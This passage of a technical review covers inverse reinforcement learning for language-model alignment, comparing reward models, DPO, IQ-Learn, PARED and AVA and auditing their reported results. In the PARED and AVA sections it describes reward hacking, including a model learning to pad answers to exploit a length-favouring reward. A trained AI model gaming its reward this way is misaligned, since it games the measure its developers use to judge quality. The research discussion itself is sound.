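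The classic objection to cloning is that errors compound. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, cite a bound of order $T^2\varepsilon$ on the mistakes a learner makes over $T$ steps if it errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in situations the expert visits. The bound grows this fast because one mistake leads to unfamiliar states and further mistakes. For a 1,000-token response and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it is 1,000, which allows every token to be wrong. Training on states that the learner itself reaches lowers the bound to $T\varepsilon$, or one mistake in this example, but requires an expert to correct the learner's drafts token by token. A fixed set of demonstrations does not include these corrections. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, cite a newer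 analysis in which cloning does not get worse with length if training minimises the loss exactly. Large networks do not reach that minimum, but theory alone still does not show that SFT needs replacing.

In text generation, the transitions are known, so an IRL learner can try out its policy without a simulator or real-world trials. However, the number of possible responses is enormous. Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than $10^{510}$ different responses of 100 tokens. No method can list all the alternatives that a demonstrator rejected, so methods must estimate every sum over responses from samples or cancel it algebraically.

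### The usual reward model is a MAP estimate

Comparisons avoid the sum. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model $r_\phi$, usually the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs one number, to maximise the Bradley–Terry likelihood

$$\log p(D\mid\phi) = \sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

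where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Zeng and colleagues show how close this is to learning from demonstrations. A demonstration records a choice among all possible responses, and a comparison records a choice between two. If the demonstrator has no default preference among responses, the same choice model gives both likelihoods.

Weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights towards zero during training, corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the weights. If the prior has mean zero and variance $s^2$, its log-density is $-\|\phi\|^2/(2s^2)$ plus a constant. Adding this log-density to the log-likelihood gives the log-posterior up to a constant, so a reward model trained with a squared penalty on its weights is a MAP estimate in the sense of Choi and Kim. Without the penalty, it is a MAP estimate under a uniform prior.

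Developers usually average the loss over the $N$ comparisons and add a penalty $\tfrac{w}{2}\|\phi\|^2$, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance $s^2 = 1/(Nw)$. Collecting ten times as much data with the same $w$ therefore makes the prior variance ten times smaller, whereas real prior knowledge would not depend on how much data arrives later. The correspondence is also only approximate for AdamW, which Zeng and colleagues call the default optimiser, because it shrinks the weights separately from its rescaled gradient step.

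To see what the MAP estimate discards, suppose five annotators compare two responses and four prefer the first. Let $d$ be the difference in reward between the responses, with a standard Gaussian prior.

| Votes for the first response | Maximum likelihood | MAP estimate | Approximate posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 1.39 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 400 of 500 | 1.39 | 1.37 | 0.11 |

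In the first row, the second response could easily be the better one. A reward model outputs only the 0.68, so this uncertain estimate looks the same as a precisely measured small difference. If all five annotators agreed, the likelihood would keep rising with $d$, and only the prior would keep the estimate finite. Unanimous labels are common because many datasets have only one label per pair.

### What comparisons leave open

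Add any function $f(x)$ of the prompt to the reward. The difference within a pair becomes

$$[r(x,y_w)+f(x)]-[r(x,y_l)+f(x)] = r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l),$$

so the likelihood does not change. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore leave the same gap as demonstrations of whole responses: the level of reward for each prompt remains unknown.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt also lead to the same optimal policy, so this ambiguity does no harm in policy training. It matters when someone compares scores across prompts, for example by blocking every response that scores below a fixed threshold. A reward network outputs a definite level for each prompt, but that level comes from the network's architecture, starting weights and conventions such as shifting the average reward to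 zero.

An exact posterior would keep the uncertainty. If the two rewards in the example have independent standard Gaussian priors, unlimited comparisons determine their difference, but their sum keeps its prior variance of 2. Each reward's marginal variance is then 0.5, half its prior value.

Comparisons can also contradict the Bradley–Terry model. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three annotators and three answers. Each annotator ranks the answers consistently, but by two votes to one the group prefers the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. No single reward reproduces this cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, and a posterior over Bradley–Terry rewards would concentrate on equal scores as votes accumulated.

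### The reward inside a DPO model

After fitting a reward model, RLHF trains the language model to score highly without moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. For each prompt it maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[r(x,y)-\kappa\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The weight $\kappa$ sets the price of departing from the reference. (Papers on this subject call it $\beta$, but it works in the opposite direction to the $\beta$ of the Boltzmann model, since a larger $\kappa$ makes the reward matter less.) To find the optimum, define

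$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\kappa},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives $\kappa\log Z(x)-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy cannot change the first term, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$.

Solving for the reward also gives

$$r(x,y) = \kappa\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \kappa\log Z(x).$$

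The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) exploits this. It puts the log-ratio into the Bradley–Terry likelihood in place of the reward and trains the language model directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\kappa\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\kappa\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big).$$

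There is no separate reward network and no sampling during training. The reward is implicit in how far the model has moved from the reference. With three possible responses and $\kappa=1$:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | −0.77 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 1.23 |

The implicit rewards are the true ones minus $\log Z = 0.77$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every class of rewards that differ only by a term depending on the prompt contains one of this form, so DPO can represent any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward can. However, DPO sets the prompt term by convention rather than from evidence. The log-ratio becomes a shaped reward when it is divided among the tokens of a response. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* shows that each token's share equals its true reward plus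 the change in value when the token is added to the partial response. A token can therefore score highly because it made good continuations possible, even if annotators didn't value the token itself.

The DPO derivation assumes that the policy is optimal for its reward, but the DPO loss does not enforce this. Zeng and colleagues describe a case where the reference model gives two answers probability 0.5 each and a third answer none, and annotators prefer the first to the second. RLHF puts all its probability on the first answer. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer has probability zero and the first does not, so the trained policy may put most of its probability on the third, which no annotator rated. In a dialogue comparison they reproduce, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's answer in 42 per cent of cases and the DPO model's in 30 per cent.

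The implicit reward was also poor at ranking responses. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward ranks the preferred response higher, Zeng and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 51 per cent for a DPO model's log-ratio, where guessing would score 50, and 71 per cent for an explicit reward model trained on the same preferences. An implicit reward can evidently be used to train a policy even if it has little use for other purposes.

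### Fitting a reward and a policy to demonstrations

Reward models normally come from comparisons, but the formula for $\pi^*$ also gives a likelihood for demonstrations. The joint problem is to find the reward whose optimal policy makes the demonstrated responses most probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood for one demonstration $(x,y)$ is

$$\frac1\kappa\Big[\nabla r_\phi(x,y)-E_{y'\sim\pi^*}\nabla r_\phi(x,y')\Big].$$

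This is the maximum-entropy gradient of Ziebart and colleagues with responses in place of paths. It raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers the reward of what the model would write. In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Sample a response from the current model and train the reward to score the demonstration above it.
2. Train the model on the new reward with reinforcement learning, with a penalty for leaving the reference.

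Zeng and colleagues, several of whom helped develop this method, tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained with SFT on the UltraChat dialogues. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions with answers graded from 1 to 10, the SFT model averaged 5.37. One round of IRL on the same dialogues raised this to 6.33, and a second round to 6.60. SPIN, which uses no reward network and applies a DPO-style loss with demonstrations as the chosen responses, reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after two.

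It isn't obvious why learning a reward should help here. Any policy with positive probabilities is optimal for the reward $\kappa\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If the reward network could represent every function, requiring the policy to be optimal for some reward would therefore rule out none of these policies, and the joint problem would have the same solution as SFT. The gain must come from how the reward network generalises, from training on the model's own samples, or from the additional compute. The results don't separate these explanations because the baseline was the finished SFT model, without an equal amount of further training.

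### Adversarial rewards and Alignment from Demonstrations

The alternating scheme is closely related to generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which uses a classifier's score as the reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, derived this for text by reversing the divergence that SFT minimises. The reversed version, which variational inference also uses, penalises a model for writing anything the demonstrator would not write, and favours one that does a few things well over one that covers everything. It requires the demonstrator's probability for each response, which nobody knows. An ideal classifier supplies the missing ratio, because its score before the logistic function is

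$$\log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

Adversarial training is unstable and takes a lot of compute, so Sun and van der Schaar's method, Alignment from Demonstrations, trains the classifier only once. A classifier trained to separate demonstrations from the original model's answers can rely on style. For example, if GPT-4 writes the demonstrations and a small model writes the answers, the classifier can recognise GPT-4's formatting or choice of verbs. Sun and van der Schaar instead used the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model's answers as positive examples and the original model's as negative ones. Both sets come from the same network, so they have fewer stylistic differences. This version scored highest with the independent reward models they used for evaluation.

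An ideal classifier for that training set would return $\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)$, which is DPO's implicit reward with $\kappa=1$. The reward therefore contains only what SFT had already learned about the demonstrations, and optimizing it would move the model further in the direction SFT moved it.

This was still useful for choosing among samples. The experiments used GPT-2 for harmlessness and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for helpfulness, both tiny by present standards. The SFT model wrote several answers, a reward picked the best, and GPT-4 judged the result:

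| Comparison | Harmless, wins | Harmless, losses | Helpful, wins | Helpful, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration reward against SFT alone | 67.7% | 17.6% | 93.2% | 2.9% |
| Preference reward against SFT alone | 48.6% | 25.4% | 94.3% | 2.1% |
| Demonstration reward against preference reward | 42.2% | 22.7% | 31.8% | 38.3% |

Sun and van der Schaar conclude that the demonstration reward matches the preference reward, though it was better on harmlessness and slightly worse on helpfulness. The large margins over SFT require many samples for each answer instead of one.

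### IQ-Learn: a reward from the logits

Another way to avoid adversarial training is to remove one of the two networks. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, observed that for an agent with a bonus for randomness, one Q-function determines both the policy and the reward. The policy is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and the reward follows from inverting the soft Bellman equation:

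$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a)-\gamma\,E_{s'}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

ValueWalk makes the same subtraction but uses an ordinary maximum instead of the soft one. Garg and colleagues proved that each reward corresponds to exactly one soft Q-function, so the adversarial optimisation over reward and policy reduces to maximising a single concave function of $Q$.

A language model's logits, the scores it turns into token probabilities, can serve as Q-values. The next state is certain, so the average over $s'$ disappears. If the chosen token has a logit of 2 and the next position offers two tokens with logits of 1 each, the next value is $\log(2e)=1.69$, and with $\gamma=1$ the chosen token's reward is 0.31. Adding 5 to both logits at the next position leaves the token probabilities unchanged, but it lowers the chosen token's reward to −4.69 and raises the rewards of the two tokens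 that can follow by 5. Rewards can therefore be read off the logits only if something besides the token probabilities fixes the logits' level.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote IQ-Learn so that this extra ingredient is visible. For each demonstrated token, their version minimises

$$-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\big(V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2.$$

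The first term is the SFT loss. Since $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, the bracketed expression is the implied reward, which is the TD error from the AVRIL section with a soft value for the next step. Setting $\lambda$ to zero recovers SFT. The squared term has the same form as a Gaussian prior on the implied reward with variance $1/(2\lambda)$, so the method also resembles MAP estimation, although the prior covers only the tokens that demonstrators wrote.

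Wulfmeier and colleagues compared SFT, GAIL and IQ-Learn on summarisation, school mathematics and translation, using T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a small PaLM 2 model. IQ-Learn improved task performance only slightly, but its responses were clearly more varied at the same quality. Unlike SFT, it did not overfit the smallest summarisation dataset. The researchers could stabilise GAIL on T5 only by starting from an SFT model, and found it very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

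For the largest T5 model, an SFT update took 1.03 seconds and an IQ-Learn update took 1.36 seconds. Adding the model's own samples added a further 1.82 seconds per update and improved diversity, but barely improved accuracy. This is probably because a language model cannot delete a token it has already written, so it learns less from practice in its own mistakes than a robot that can learn to steer back after drifting off course.

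Those samples did matter for the reward. To see whether the learned reward tracked quality, Wulfmeier and colleagues added it up over each response and compared the ranking with standard metrics. They used the version that mixes in some of the model's own output:

| Task and metric | Rank correlation, IQ-Learn | Rank correlation, SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
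| School mathematics, correct answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

ROUGE and BLEU count words and phrases shared with a reference text, so the first two rows show that the reward tracks similarity to the demonstrations. Only the last row measures correctness, and the reward predicts it only weakly.

### PARED: a small reward that people can read

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) returns to hand-chosen features, as in Abbeel and Ng's original method. Its system, PARED, describes each response by eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, the shares of five topics, and the length. A logistic classifier learns to separate demonstrations from the model's responses using these features, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that a response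 is a demonstration. The classifier has only 44 coefficients, so a person can inspect them to see which features raise the reward.

GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and each audience had its own classifier. During training, PARED kept refitting the classifiers to the model's latest responses. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the result to the original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ignoring ties:

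| Training method | Starting from Instruct | Starting from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 79.0% | n/a |
| DPO, demonstrations as chosen responses | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the average of the two scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| PARED without the length feature | 84.6% | 84.6% |

Applying PARED after SFT improved on SFT alone, but replacing SFT with the standard version of PARED gave worse results than SFT. When training started from the Instruct model, learning the weights from demonstrations did no better than averaging the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, which suggests that much of the signal came from the model that supplied those scores. The choice of features also mattered a great deal, since dropping length raised the Instruct result by 12 points, more than the gain from adding PARED to SFT.

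Length was also a loophole. With a frozen classifier, the SFT-initialised model learned to write longer and longer answers, from 574 tokens on average to 1,480, and its win rate was only 58.1 per cent. The coefficients explained why, since both audiences' classifiers rewarded length. Refitting kept the average near 648 tokens. (A later section covers such over-optimisation.)

With 500 demonstrations, PARED reached about 65 per cent from either starting point, compared with 58 per cent for SFT. On the UltraFeedback prompts, it reached 71.7 per cent from Instruct, compared with 56.1 per cent for SFT. With a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, PARED after SFT reached 61.8 per cent, but reinforcement learning on the two plain scores reached 75.9 per cent. All these figures come from a single judge model, which Wiliński and colleagues caution may favour certain styles or lengths. The demonstrations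 also came from a language model, although the paper's title suggests otherwise.

### Reasoning, and the case for an explicit reward

For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, so developers can train reasoning models without learning a reward. IRL is of interest where worked solutions exist but no checker does. According to Wiliński and colleagues, *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains a reasoning model together with a critic that compares its answers with an expert's, which is adversarial imitation applied to reasoning. The feature-matching method of Jelassi and colleagues can also be used without a checker. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) keeps the checker and adds a classifier trained on human demonstrations, to make it harder for the model to satisfy the checker with answers no person would write.

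A reward inferred from expert solutions could improve a model's scores without capturing good reasoning. Sun and van der Schaar's 2025 survey cites experiments in which even spurious rewards raised mathematics results considerably, apparently because training taught the models a more effective answer format. A fair test of a learned reward would therefore compare it with a spurious reward as well as with SFT.

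The survey's stronger arguments for an explicit reward are that it can rank several answers after training and can learn from people who can recognise a good answer but could not write one, neither of which SFT can do. Learning a reward is worth the extra work when someone will reuse it to select answers, combine it with preference data or inspect it. If the only goal is to imitate a large set of good demonstrations, SFT remains hard to beat for the work involved. IQ-Learn's accuracy gains over SFT were small, and PARED's best result with the full feature set still began with SFT.

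## Approximated Variational Alignment: a reward distribution for every token

The methods in the previous section return a single reward or leave the reward implicit in the policy. Approximated Variational Alignment (AVA) instead gives each token's reward a Gaussian distribution. Yuang Cai, Yuyu Yuan and two colleagues introduced it in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2025). They object that the usual reward model learns only the difference between a chosen and a rejected response. They also object that it scores only the finished text, although people can often say which part of an answer they disliked.

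AVA has one version for demonstrations, AVA-d, and one for preference pairs, AVA-p. Neither kind of data determines the absolute level of a reward or how it is divided among tokens, so AVA's prior and other conventions must determine both.

### AVRIL's objective for tokens

AVA-d is AVRIL with text as the recorded behaviour. With $y_{1:t}$ for the text so far and $y_{t+1}$ for the next token, it maximises, for each demonstrated text,

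$$\sum_{t=1}^{|y|-2}\Big[\log B(y_{t+1}\mid y_{1:t}) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(\cdot\mid y_{1:t+1})\,\|\,p\big) + \lambda\log q_\phi(\delta_t\mid y_{1:t+1})\Big],$$

$$\delta_t = Q(y_{1:t},y_{t+1})-\gamma\,Q(y_{1:t+1},y_{t+2}).$$

Here $B$ is the Boltzmann policy for the Q-values, $q_\phi$ is the reward distribution and $p$ is a standard Gaussian prior. If a network can output any Q-values, the first term is the negative of the SFT loss. The other two terms are AVRIL's prior term and its penalty on the TD error $\delta_t$.

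Each TD error depends on the following token, so the sum stops one token before the end. As written, AVA-d therefore doesn't train the choice of the last token or the reward for the complete text.

### From probabilities to implied rewards

A pre-trained language model supplies token probabilities, which AVA has to convert into Q-values. The exact inverse of the Boltzmann formula is the logarithm of the probability, plus any constant for each state. Cai and colleagues instead use

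$$Q(y_{1:t},y_{t+1}) = \log\frac{e^{\alpha\pi(y_{t+1}\mid y_{1:t})}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\alpha\pi(y'\mid y_{1:t})}},$$

which puts the probabilities themselves into the exponentials. They call this a "non-strict inversion" and suggest tuning $\alpha$. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so with $\alpha=1$ the logarithm of the denominator is always about 10.82, and the Q-value is simply the probability minus 10.82. Converting these Q-values back into a policy with $\beta=1$ would give a token that the model was certain of a probability of only 0.005 per cent.

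Take the text "Carts wait" followed by an end marker, with $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=1$. Cai and Yuan (2026), in *X-KD*, use these settings in a later method built on the same formula. Suppose the reward head gives each token a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5:

| Token | Probability | AVA's Q-value | TD error | Log-density of TD error | Soft Bellman reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carts | 0.70 | −10.12 | 0.30 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
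| wait | 0.40 | −10.42 | −0.45 | −0.63 | −0.92 |
| End marker | 0.85 | −9.97 | none | none | −0.16 |

With this formula, the TD error is the token's probability minus the next token's. "Carts" has a positive implied reward because the model gave it a higher probability than "wait". If the probability of "wait" had been 0.9, the implied reward of "Carts" would have been −0.2. A predictable token therefore gets a positive implied reward when a surprising one follows it, which has no obvious connection with quality.

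The last column applies the soft Bellman inversion from the previous section, with log-probabilities as Q-values. It subtracts the value of the whole next state instead of the Q-value of the next token. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, show that such rewards add up to the log-probability of the whole response plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the example, the rewards add up to −1.44, the logarithm of $0.7\times0.4\times0.85$.

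AVA's TD errors add up to −0.15, which is the first Q-value minus the last. With $\gamma=1$, all the Q-values in between cancel, so the total for a long answer would depend only on how predictable its first token and end marker were. With $\gamma=0.9$, the tokens in between also affect the total, but each additional token lowers it by about 1, because a tenth of the 10.82 no longer cancels. The learned rewards need not match these totals exactly, since the prior also influences them. In AVA-d, however, the TD errors are the only part of the objective that fits the reward head to the demonstrations.

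Soft Bellman rewards have a different weakness, because they are highest for text the model can easily predict. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls this a triviality bias and corrects for it by comparing a model fine-tuned on good examples from one domain with a general model.

AVA's conversion also changes how the policy learns. Cai and colleagues describe the first term of AVA-d as identical to SFT, but their formula uses the probability rather than its logarithm. Raising a demonstrated token's probability from 0.001 to 0.101 therefore increases the term by the same amount as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. Under SFT, the first change improves the log-likelihood by 4.6 and the second by 0.12. AVA-d thus pushes the model far less than SFT does to learn tokens to which it assigns low probability.

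### Two heads and a set of attention weights

The reward model is a transformer with two output layers, or heads. At each position, the Q-value head returns a Q-value for every token in the vocabulary, and the reward head returns the mean and standard deviation of the reward. Both heads use the same hidden state, the network's internal summary of the text so far. The published equations compute the reward for choosing token $t+1$ from the hidden state at token $t$. In a decoder such as GPT-2, that state does not depend on token $t+1$, so a working implementation has to take the reward from the next position.

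Cai and colleagues then multiply the outputs of both heads by a weight for each position, an idea they took from the Preference Transformer, a reward model for control tasks. The weight is the average attention that all positions pay to that one:

$$w_t = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{softmax}\big(\{q_i\cdot k_{t'}\}_{t'=1}^{|y|}\big)_t,$$

where $q_i$ and $k_{t'}$ are the network's attention queries and keys. The weights in a text add up to 1, so in a 100-token text the average weight is 0.01. The heads have to learn outputs large enough to compensate, and how large depends on the length of the text. Because the formula covers the whole text, the reward of an early token also changes when later tokens change. That departs from the decision process on which the derivation rests, where a token's reward depends only on the text up to and including that token.

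### Learning from pairs

For preference pairs, Cai and colleagues want the reward distribution to be close to two posteriors. One is conditioned on the chosen texts $P^+$, and the other on the demonstrator having written something other than the rejected texts $P^-$. They derive the bound

$$E_{q_\phi}\big[\log p(P^+\mid R)+\log\big(1-p(P^-\mid R)\big)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(R)\,\|\,p(R)\big).$$

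This bound contains the prior term once, whereas the sum of the two divergences would contain it twice. The single prior term is better because maximising the bound then yields the ordinary posterior given both kinds of evidence. Minimising the sum would instead yield a posterior that uses the square root of the combined likelihood, as if there were half as much data.

The training objective replaces $\log(1-p)$ with a different function, $-\log p$, summed over the rejected tokens. A 20-token text whose tokens each have probability 0.3 has a total probability of about one in 29 billion. Learning that the demonstrator did not write exactly this text gives almost no evidence about the reward, so the derived term, $\log(1-p)$, would have hardly any effect. The replacement gives rejected texts more influence on training, but the objective no longer follows from the bound.

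It can also grow without limit. Suppose the probability of a chosen token falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while that of a rejected token falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The objective loses 0.7 on the first and gains 2.3 on the second, so it increases overall even though the chosen text has become less likely. The TD penalty doesn't prevent this, because it involves only the Q-values of tokens in the recorded texts. A network can make a rejected token arbitrarily improbable by raising the Q-value of some token that appears in neither response.

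This problem affects a Q-value head that can output any number. Cai and colleagues' conversion from probabilities bounds the rejected term, since a probability cannot fall below zero. With $\alpha=\beta=1$ and a large vocabulary, the rejected term for each token equals $-p$ plus a constant, where $p$ is the token's probability. For small $p$, $-p$ is almost the same as $\log(1-p)$. In this version, AVA-p mainly raises the summed probabilities of the chosen tokens and lowers those of the rejected tokens.

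AVA-p also has an auxiliary term that ranks the two texts directly:

$$\sum_{(y^+,y^-)}\sigma\big(E[R(y^+)]-E[R(y^-)]\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the rewards are those at the last position. The Bradley–Terry objective is similar but takes the logarithm of $\sigma$. Without the logarithm, badly misranked pairs have little influence. If the rejected text's reward is higher by 4, the gradient is about 56 times smaller than under Bradley–Terry. That may help with mislabelled pairs, but it also makes large errors slow to correct. The ranking term depends only on the reward difference, and Cai and colleagues criticised the usual reward model for this same limitation.

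### Reward accuracy

A reward model ranks a pair correctly if it gives the chosen response the higher reward. Cai and colleagues measured how often this happened on Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness comparisons and on OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. They started from GPT-2 with 117 million parameters or BART with 140 million:

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-2, harmless | GPT-2, helpful | GPT-2, summary | BART, harmless | BART, helpful | BART, summary |
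|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 70.02 | 69.39 | 59.27 | 68.96 | 67.56 | 59.27 |
| Preference Transformer | 70.26 | 71.37 | 59.31 | 71.32 | 72.37 | 56.91 |
| AVA-p | 70.27 | 72.37 | 61.79 | 72.30 | 74.84 | 64.31 |
| AVA-p without attention weights | 70.06 | 69.81 | 60.55 | 70.73 | 69.32 | 58.89 |
| AVA-p without ranking term | 70.06 | 69.81 | 60.55 | 70.73 | 69.32 | 58.58 |
| AVA-p without rejected-text term | 70.54 | 69.75 | 62.06 | 70.36 | 69.15 | 58.65 |
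| AVA-d, chosen texts only | 70.54 | 69.75 | 62.06 | 70.36 | 69.15 | 59.00 |
| AVA-p without TD penalty and prior | 69.48 | 68.87 | 58.96 | 67.46 | 65.38 | 58.46 |

AVA-p beats both baselines in every column, leading the better one by 0.01 to 5 percentage points. It also stayed ahead on Anthropic's helpfulness data when Cai and colleagues repeated the comparison with Flan-T5 models of 76 to 783 million parameters. Combining the six models trained with each objective gave RewardBench scores of 59.8 for AVA-p, 57.1 for the Preference Transformer and 55.9 for Bradley–Terry.

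The rows that test AVA's components are hard to trust. Removing the attention weights and removing the ranking term gave the same accuracy, to a hundredth of a percentage point, in five of six columns. AVA-d matches the version of AVA-p without the rejected-text term just as closely, although that version still uses the rejected texts for ranking. Different training objectives are very unlikely to agree so exactly. A copying error or reused results could explain the matches, but the paper contains no explanation, and the same figures appear in the preprint and the conference version. The matching figures also affect the result that Cai and colleagues call surprising, that AVA-d reaches the highest accuracy in two of the six columns without seeing a rejected response.

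The last row has no such duplicate. Without the TD penalty and the prior, accuracy was 0.8 to 9.5 points below AVA-p's, and below Bradley–Terry's in every column, so the two terms together seem to help. None of the variants replaces the Gaussian with a single reward per token, so the experiment cannot show whether the distribution helps. The researchers also state in the preprint's checklist that they report no measures of variation and ran no significance tests.

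### Best-of-N, PPO and direct optimisation

A more accurate reward model is useful if it leads to better text. Cai and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the language model to earn more reward. For PPO, Cai and colleagues used only the reward models based on GPT-2. In direct optimisation, AVA-p trains the language model itself, with no separate reward model. Each entry gives AVA-p's wins, ties and losses in per cent:

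| Method and opponent | Harmless | Helpful | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, against one random sample | 43.0 / 17.4 / 39.6 | 26.1 / 50.4 / 23.5 | 60.2 / 0.8 / 39.0 |
| Best-of-N, against Bradley–Terry | 28.8 / 42.6 / 28.6 | 13.2 / 76.1 / 10.7 | 34.6 / 34.5 / 30.9 |
| PPO, against SFT | 42.5 / 23.4 / 34.1 | 23.3 / 58.8 / 18.0 | 73.8 / 1.4 / 24.7 |
| PPO, against Bradley–Terry | 9.2 / 81.7 / 9.1 | 1.8 / 97.2 / 1.0 | 18.5 / 66.3 / 15.2 |
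| Direct, against SFT | 37.1 / 28.9 / 34.0 | 22.5 / 59.6 / 17.9 | 59.0 / 7.3 / 33.7 |
| Direct, against DPO | 13.7 / 73.8 / 12.5 | 14.4 / 72.4 / 13.2 | 44.9 / 11.0 / 44.1 |

AVA-p wins more often than it loses in every comparison, but most of its leads over Bradley–Terry and DPO are tiny. On helpfulness, PPO with AVA-p's reward beat PPO with Bradley–Terry's on 1.8 per cent of prompts, lost on 1.0 per cent and tied on 97.2 per cent. At these rates, a sign test would need about 1,700 prompts to separate the two methods at the 5 per cent level. On harmlessness, the lead is 0.1 points and the test would need about 700,000 prompts. The high rate of ties suggests that the two rewards trained nearly the same policy, or that the evaluation could rarely distinguish their answers. AVA-p's lead over Bradley–Terry is clearer on summaries, at 3.3 points after PPO.

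According to the conference version, direct optimisation "achieves little improvement over the DPO baseline in most tasks". AVA-d's result on demonstrations is stronger. On general instructions with answers by GPT-4, it beat SFT on 58.1 per cent of prompts and lost on 34.7 per cent. It also beat DPO trained on pairs built by Alignment from Demonstrations, winning on 57.2 per cent and losing on 35.9 per cent. On mathematics, it beat SFT by a smaller margin, 47.0 per cent to 43.3, and tied with the DPO variant at 44.3 per cent each. Cai and colleagues did not test which part of AVA-d produced the gain over SFT. It could come from the reward terms or from a policy loss that puts less weight on unlikely tokens.

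The paper presents the win rates as evidence that AVA reduces reward hacking, but a better final policy can have other causes, such as a more accurate reward model. In reward hacking, the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stagnates or falls, so a test has to track both during training. The paper reports results only for finished policies.

### What the standard deviations mean

AVA's PPO objective adds up the expected rewards of all tokens, and its ranking term also uses expected rewards. This is the right choice for maximizing average return, by Ramachandran and Amir's theorem. But it means that no step after training uses the standard deviations, and Cai and colleagues never check whether they match the size of the errors. AVRIL's poor calibration in gridworlds is a reason to expect that AVA's standard deviations are poorly calibrated too.

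The objective itself is another. If the reward head can choose a mean and variance freely for each token, and $\lambda$ is small, its best choice is approximately

$$\mu_t \approx \lambda\,\delta_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2 \approx 1-\lambda+\lambda\,\delta_t^2.$$

With the $\lambda=0.001$ that X-KD uses, the reward of "Carts" has a mean of 0.0003 and a standard deviation of 0.9995, almost exactly the prior. Adding a thousand more copies of the same text changes neither number, because each copy adds another prior term along with another TD term. An exact posterior would become narrower wherever the data are informative.

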